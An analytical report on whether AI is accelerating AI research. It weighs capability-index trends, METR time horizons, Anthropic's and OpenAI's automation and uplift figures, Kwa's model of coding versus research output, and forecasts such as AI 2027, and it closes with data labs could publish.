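If AI is speeding up its own development, capabilities should eventually improve faster from one model to the next than they did in the past. Laboratories' figures on automation and productivity can change sooner, but it is harder to tell what they mean for progress.

### Trends in capability

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen in a straight line since September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning training. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 162.

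If the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as the earlier cross-check assumed, a straight line means effective compute is growing at a constant rate. Progress therefore sped up once, when reasoning models arrived, and has not visibly sped up again. Coding agents can't explain that speedup, because it came before Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Since then, agents have taken over most of the coding at Anthropic, but the slope of the index has stayed about the same.

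AI could be contributing to progress even if the slope is constant. Ideas may be getting harder to find, in which case the line might have flattened without AI's help. In addition, models released in September 2026 came out of research from earlier months, so the effect of that summer's agents would appear only in later models.

The overall score can also hide differences between fields. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167, according to Epoch AI. AI research depends heavily on software engineering, so that score is worth following alongside the overall one when looking for feedback.

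METR's time horizon seems to show a clearer acceleration. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the horizon now doubles about every four months, compared with seven months on the earlier trend. It gives three examples:

| Model | Approximate date | Time horizon | Average doubling time since the previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes | – |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | A year later | 1.5 hours | 2.7 months |
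| Claude Opus 4.6 | Another year later | 12 hours | 4 months |

The last column is a new calculation. These three models alone suggest that growth slowed in the second year, just as coding agents became useful. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show that the change from seven months to four is relative to the years before 2024 and is not evidence that progress kept accelerating afterwards.

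The measure is also unreliable at the top of its range. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. With its present tasks, METR could not reliably distinguish a model with a 16-hour horizon from one with a 60-hour horizon, even though the gap is almost two doublings, or more than seven months of progress at the recent pace. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress accelerated later in 2026.

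### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures on automation. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code. The figure counts lines of production code that Anthropic's software can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because the software misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include automatically generated code that no person wrote. Company leaders have also given estimates of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code.

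A newer measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, covers research as well as coding. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without humans. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the two levels that matter most now. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says Claude "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

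Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic rated the work using internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's own work.

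The index measures a share of work, so it doesn't translate directly into speed. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26% of researchers' time and now take none, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35 times as fast if nothing else changed. The true gain could be larger because Claude also speeds up many of the other tasks, but it could be smaller if much of the 26% is new work that nobody would have done without Claude.

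OpenAI's best-known figure is a 100-fold rise in the share of its research compute that coding agents use, but the company didn't report the share itself. Because a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less, and it may still be small. Cunningham and colleagues read the increase as a sign that AI has become much more valuable in research. The increase shows that OpenAI was willing to give agents compute it could have used for experiments, but not what the company gained by doing so.

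OpenAI reported in September that, by mid-August, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. Before June, they had run for less total time than the humans worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. Researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 a day.

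Running time is a poor measure of results, because an agent that runs all night on a bad idea counts as much as one that finds an improvement. The newsletter The Rundown AI points out that the figures also include people in research support roles. More than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours still needed human intervention, and OpenAI's success charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

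OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. Fortune (2026) reports that the company used its own metrics to judge whether it had met the goal, and defined the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Under this definition, people still choose the research questions.

One of the few outside checks uses OpenAI's public code. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and had language models estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of contributors' days in the second quarter of 2026 included work that would have taken that engineer more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have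 built less or built it differently.

| Measure | Latest figure | What it counts | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's code share | Over 80% | Merged lines that Claude wrote | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's automation index | 26% | Research and development that Claude leads | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's coding inference | 100-fold rise in six months | Share of research compute | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agent workdays | 3.1 per human workday | Agents' running time | OpenAI |
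| Very large Codex contributions | 8% of contributor-days | Estimated human effort | Epoch AI |

### How much faster people work with AI

A randomised trial is the most reliable way to measure uplift. METR ran one in early 2025, randomly choosing which tasks experienced open-source developers could use AI for. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, but the trial is still a good reason to be careful with people's estimates of their own productivity.

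METR found it hard to repeat the trial with newer tools. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour on tasks they had chosen themselves. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). The study therefore lost the people and tasks likely to benefit most from AI, which would make the measured uplift too low.

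More recent figures come from surveys. In METR's 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4× to 2×. In a March 2026 poll, 130 people in Anthropic's research teams reported a median uplift of 4× from working with Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI. The question covered projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude work that became worthwhile only because of AI.

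Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat lower than 4×, partly because respondents may not have thought carefully about the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* raises a similar doubt about an earlier Anthropic risk report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6, citing evidence that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also objects that the report's argument did not account for how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

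### Why faster coding is not equally faster research

By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the real productivity gain. METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the increase implies for a researcher's total output, which he calls researcher uplift. In his simplest model:

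researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding before AI)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI helps with nothing else, eight times as much code gives an uplift of 8^0.5, or about 2.8×.

Kwa finds that this result hardly depends on how well extra code can substitute for other research work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers move most of their time to other tasks, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. The time saved then raises their total output 2.75-fold. If code is a very good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so AI needs to make each hour only 4.2 times as productive, and total output rises 3.1-fold.

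The value of the extra code is a larger uncertainty. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's rough central figure is that Anthropic's new code is 1.83 times as wordy, which would reduce the real increase from 8× to 4.4×. With that adjustment, his model that also allows for smaller gains on important code gives an uplift of about 1.8× to 2.1×.

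Researchers may also write code that is barely useful because it has become easy or fun to write. Some of Anthropic's code goes into products, which can bring in revenue without improving the next model. Kwa's overall estimate is an uplift of around 2.5×, and he stresses that others at METR disagree.

Researchers' output is still only one input to AI progress. Kwa uses a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which overall research speed grows with researcher uplift to the power of 0.55 and compute to the power of 0.45. With compute fixed, the estimates above translate as follows:

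| Basis for the estimate | Researcher uplift | Overall research speed |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2026 survey, low end | 1.4× | 1.2× |
| METR's 2026 survey, high end | 2× | 1.5× |
| Kwa's overall estimate | 2.5× | 1.7× |
| Kwa's simplest model | 2.8× | 1.8× |
| Anthropic's staff survey | 4× | 2.1× |

Only the 1.8× comes from Kwa, and METR's survey did not focus on AI researchers. The exponents are also uncertain, so the last column is a rough guide.

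A speed-up of this size would be hard to see in the ECI. Suppose software had been improving 3× a year and training compute 5×, and software progress then became 1.8 times as fast. Total growth would rise from 1.18 to 1.56 OOMs a year, only about a third, because faster software research wouldn't increase the supply of chips. The index would climb between 18 and 19 points a year instead of 14. After six months, the best score would be just over two points above the old trend, which is less than the difference between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. AI could therefore be contributing substantially to research without a visible change in the capability trend.

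### Evidence against a large acceleration

In the April 2026 documentation for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its overall pace of progress and judged AI's contribution to be "well short of" that. It found the gains mainly in engineering and much less in research judgment. This is hard to reconcile with the staff survey, since an uplift of 4× would imply a little more than a doubling under Greenblatt's formula. Either the staff overestimated their gains or progress depends more on compute than the formula assumes. Anthropic hasn't published the method behind its finding, and it made this judgment before the share of research led by Claude rose to 26%.

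Ramez Naam, a technology writer, is also sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's agents have become much more common without becoming much better at the work that matters most for feedback. Even then, researchers could get more done by using similarly capable agents more often.

An independent test found a similar gap between engineering and research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Two cases don't show how often agents fail, but the original authors were unusually well placed to judge the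 results.

Anthropic's agents did much better than two human researchers on a problem with a clear score. They had to find out how well a weak AI model could supervise a stronger one. The researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

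Anthropic also tested judgment more directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It had various models suggest the next step, and another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, compared their suggestions with the researcher's choice. It rated Opus 4.5's suggestion as better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions as better only about 20% of the time. The models are getting better at catching mistakes, but the test doesn't show that they choose better than researchers in general.

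IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* similarly finds empirical evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research, but says much less is understood about how far this will accelerate capabilities.

### Checking the forecasts

In a pilot study METR published in August 2025, forecasters estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. They made these estimates before most of the evidence above existed.

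To meet the test of tripling, effective compute growth would have to rise from its baseline of 1.18 OOMs a year to 3.53. If training compute kept growing 5× a year, software would have to supply the other 2.83 OOMs, about six times its baseline rate. No current uplift estimate is close to that.

Other forecasts seem more confident partly because they are about a different event. In May 2026, Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Such a system could exist without tripling the growth of effective compute if experiments or chips were still scarce.

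AI 2027 makes more detailed predictions that can be checked. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the measurable ones had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The scenario was published in April 2025 and predicted a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months later. At 65% of that pace, the same progress would take 35 months, until around March 2028. That is close to Kokotajlo's more recent median of mid-2028 for an automated coder.

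The scenario's prediction about research speed has held up better so far. In the scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026, which is consistent with both Kwa's estimates and Anthropic's finding of less than a doubling. In the forecast behind the scenario, the speed-up reaches fivefold once the superhuman coder arrives. Under Greenblatt's formula, with compute fixed, that would require a researcher uplift of about 19×.

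### What laboratories could publish

Better data from the laboratories would narrow these estimates considerably. Cunningham and colleagues have drawn up a list of figures that they think companies could share without giving away much. The most useful ones would fill specific gaps in the calculations above, and Kwa's analysis adds the figure on researchers' time:

| What a company could publish | What it would help to measure |
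|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024, including post-training | How fast software efficiency is growing |
| Software gains at several model sizes | Whether progress could continue on fixed hardware |
| Yearly research spending on staff, experiments and AI agents | How fast research effort is growing, and so the returns to research |
| Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority | Growth in research labour, without staff who do other work |
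| Time researchers spend on coding and on other tasks | How much extra code adds to research |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | AI's contribution to results |

Compute gets cheaper every year while wages do not, so a company that published spending figures would also have to publish a price index for its own research costs. Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of the kind described earlier, which would compare newer models with older ones. Most existing studies compare using AI with not using it.

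Both leading laboratories support more disclosure. OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to report progress towards self-improving AI, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Anthropic plans to keep publishing its index and to bring in independent evaluators, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Those evaluators would need access to the underlying work records, because the 26% figure alone doesn't show which tasks Claude now leads, how long they used to take people, or whether they helped to produce a better model.
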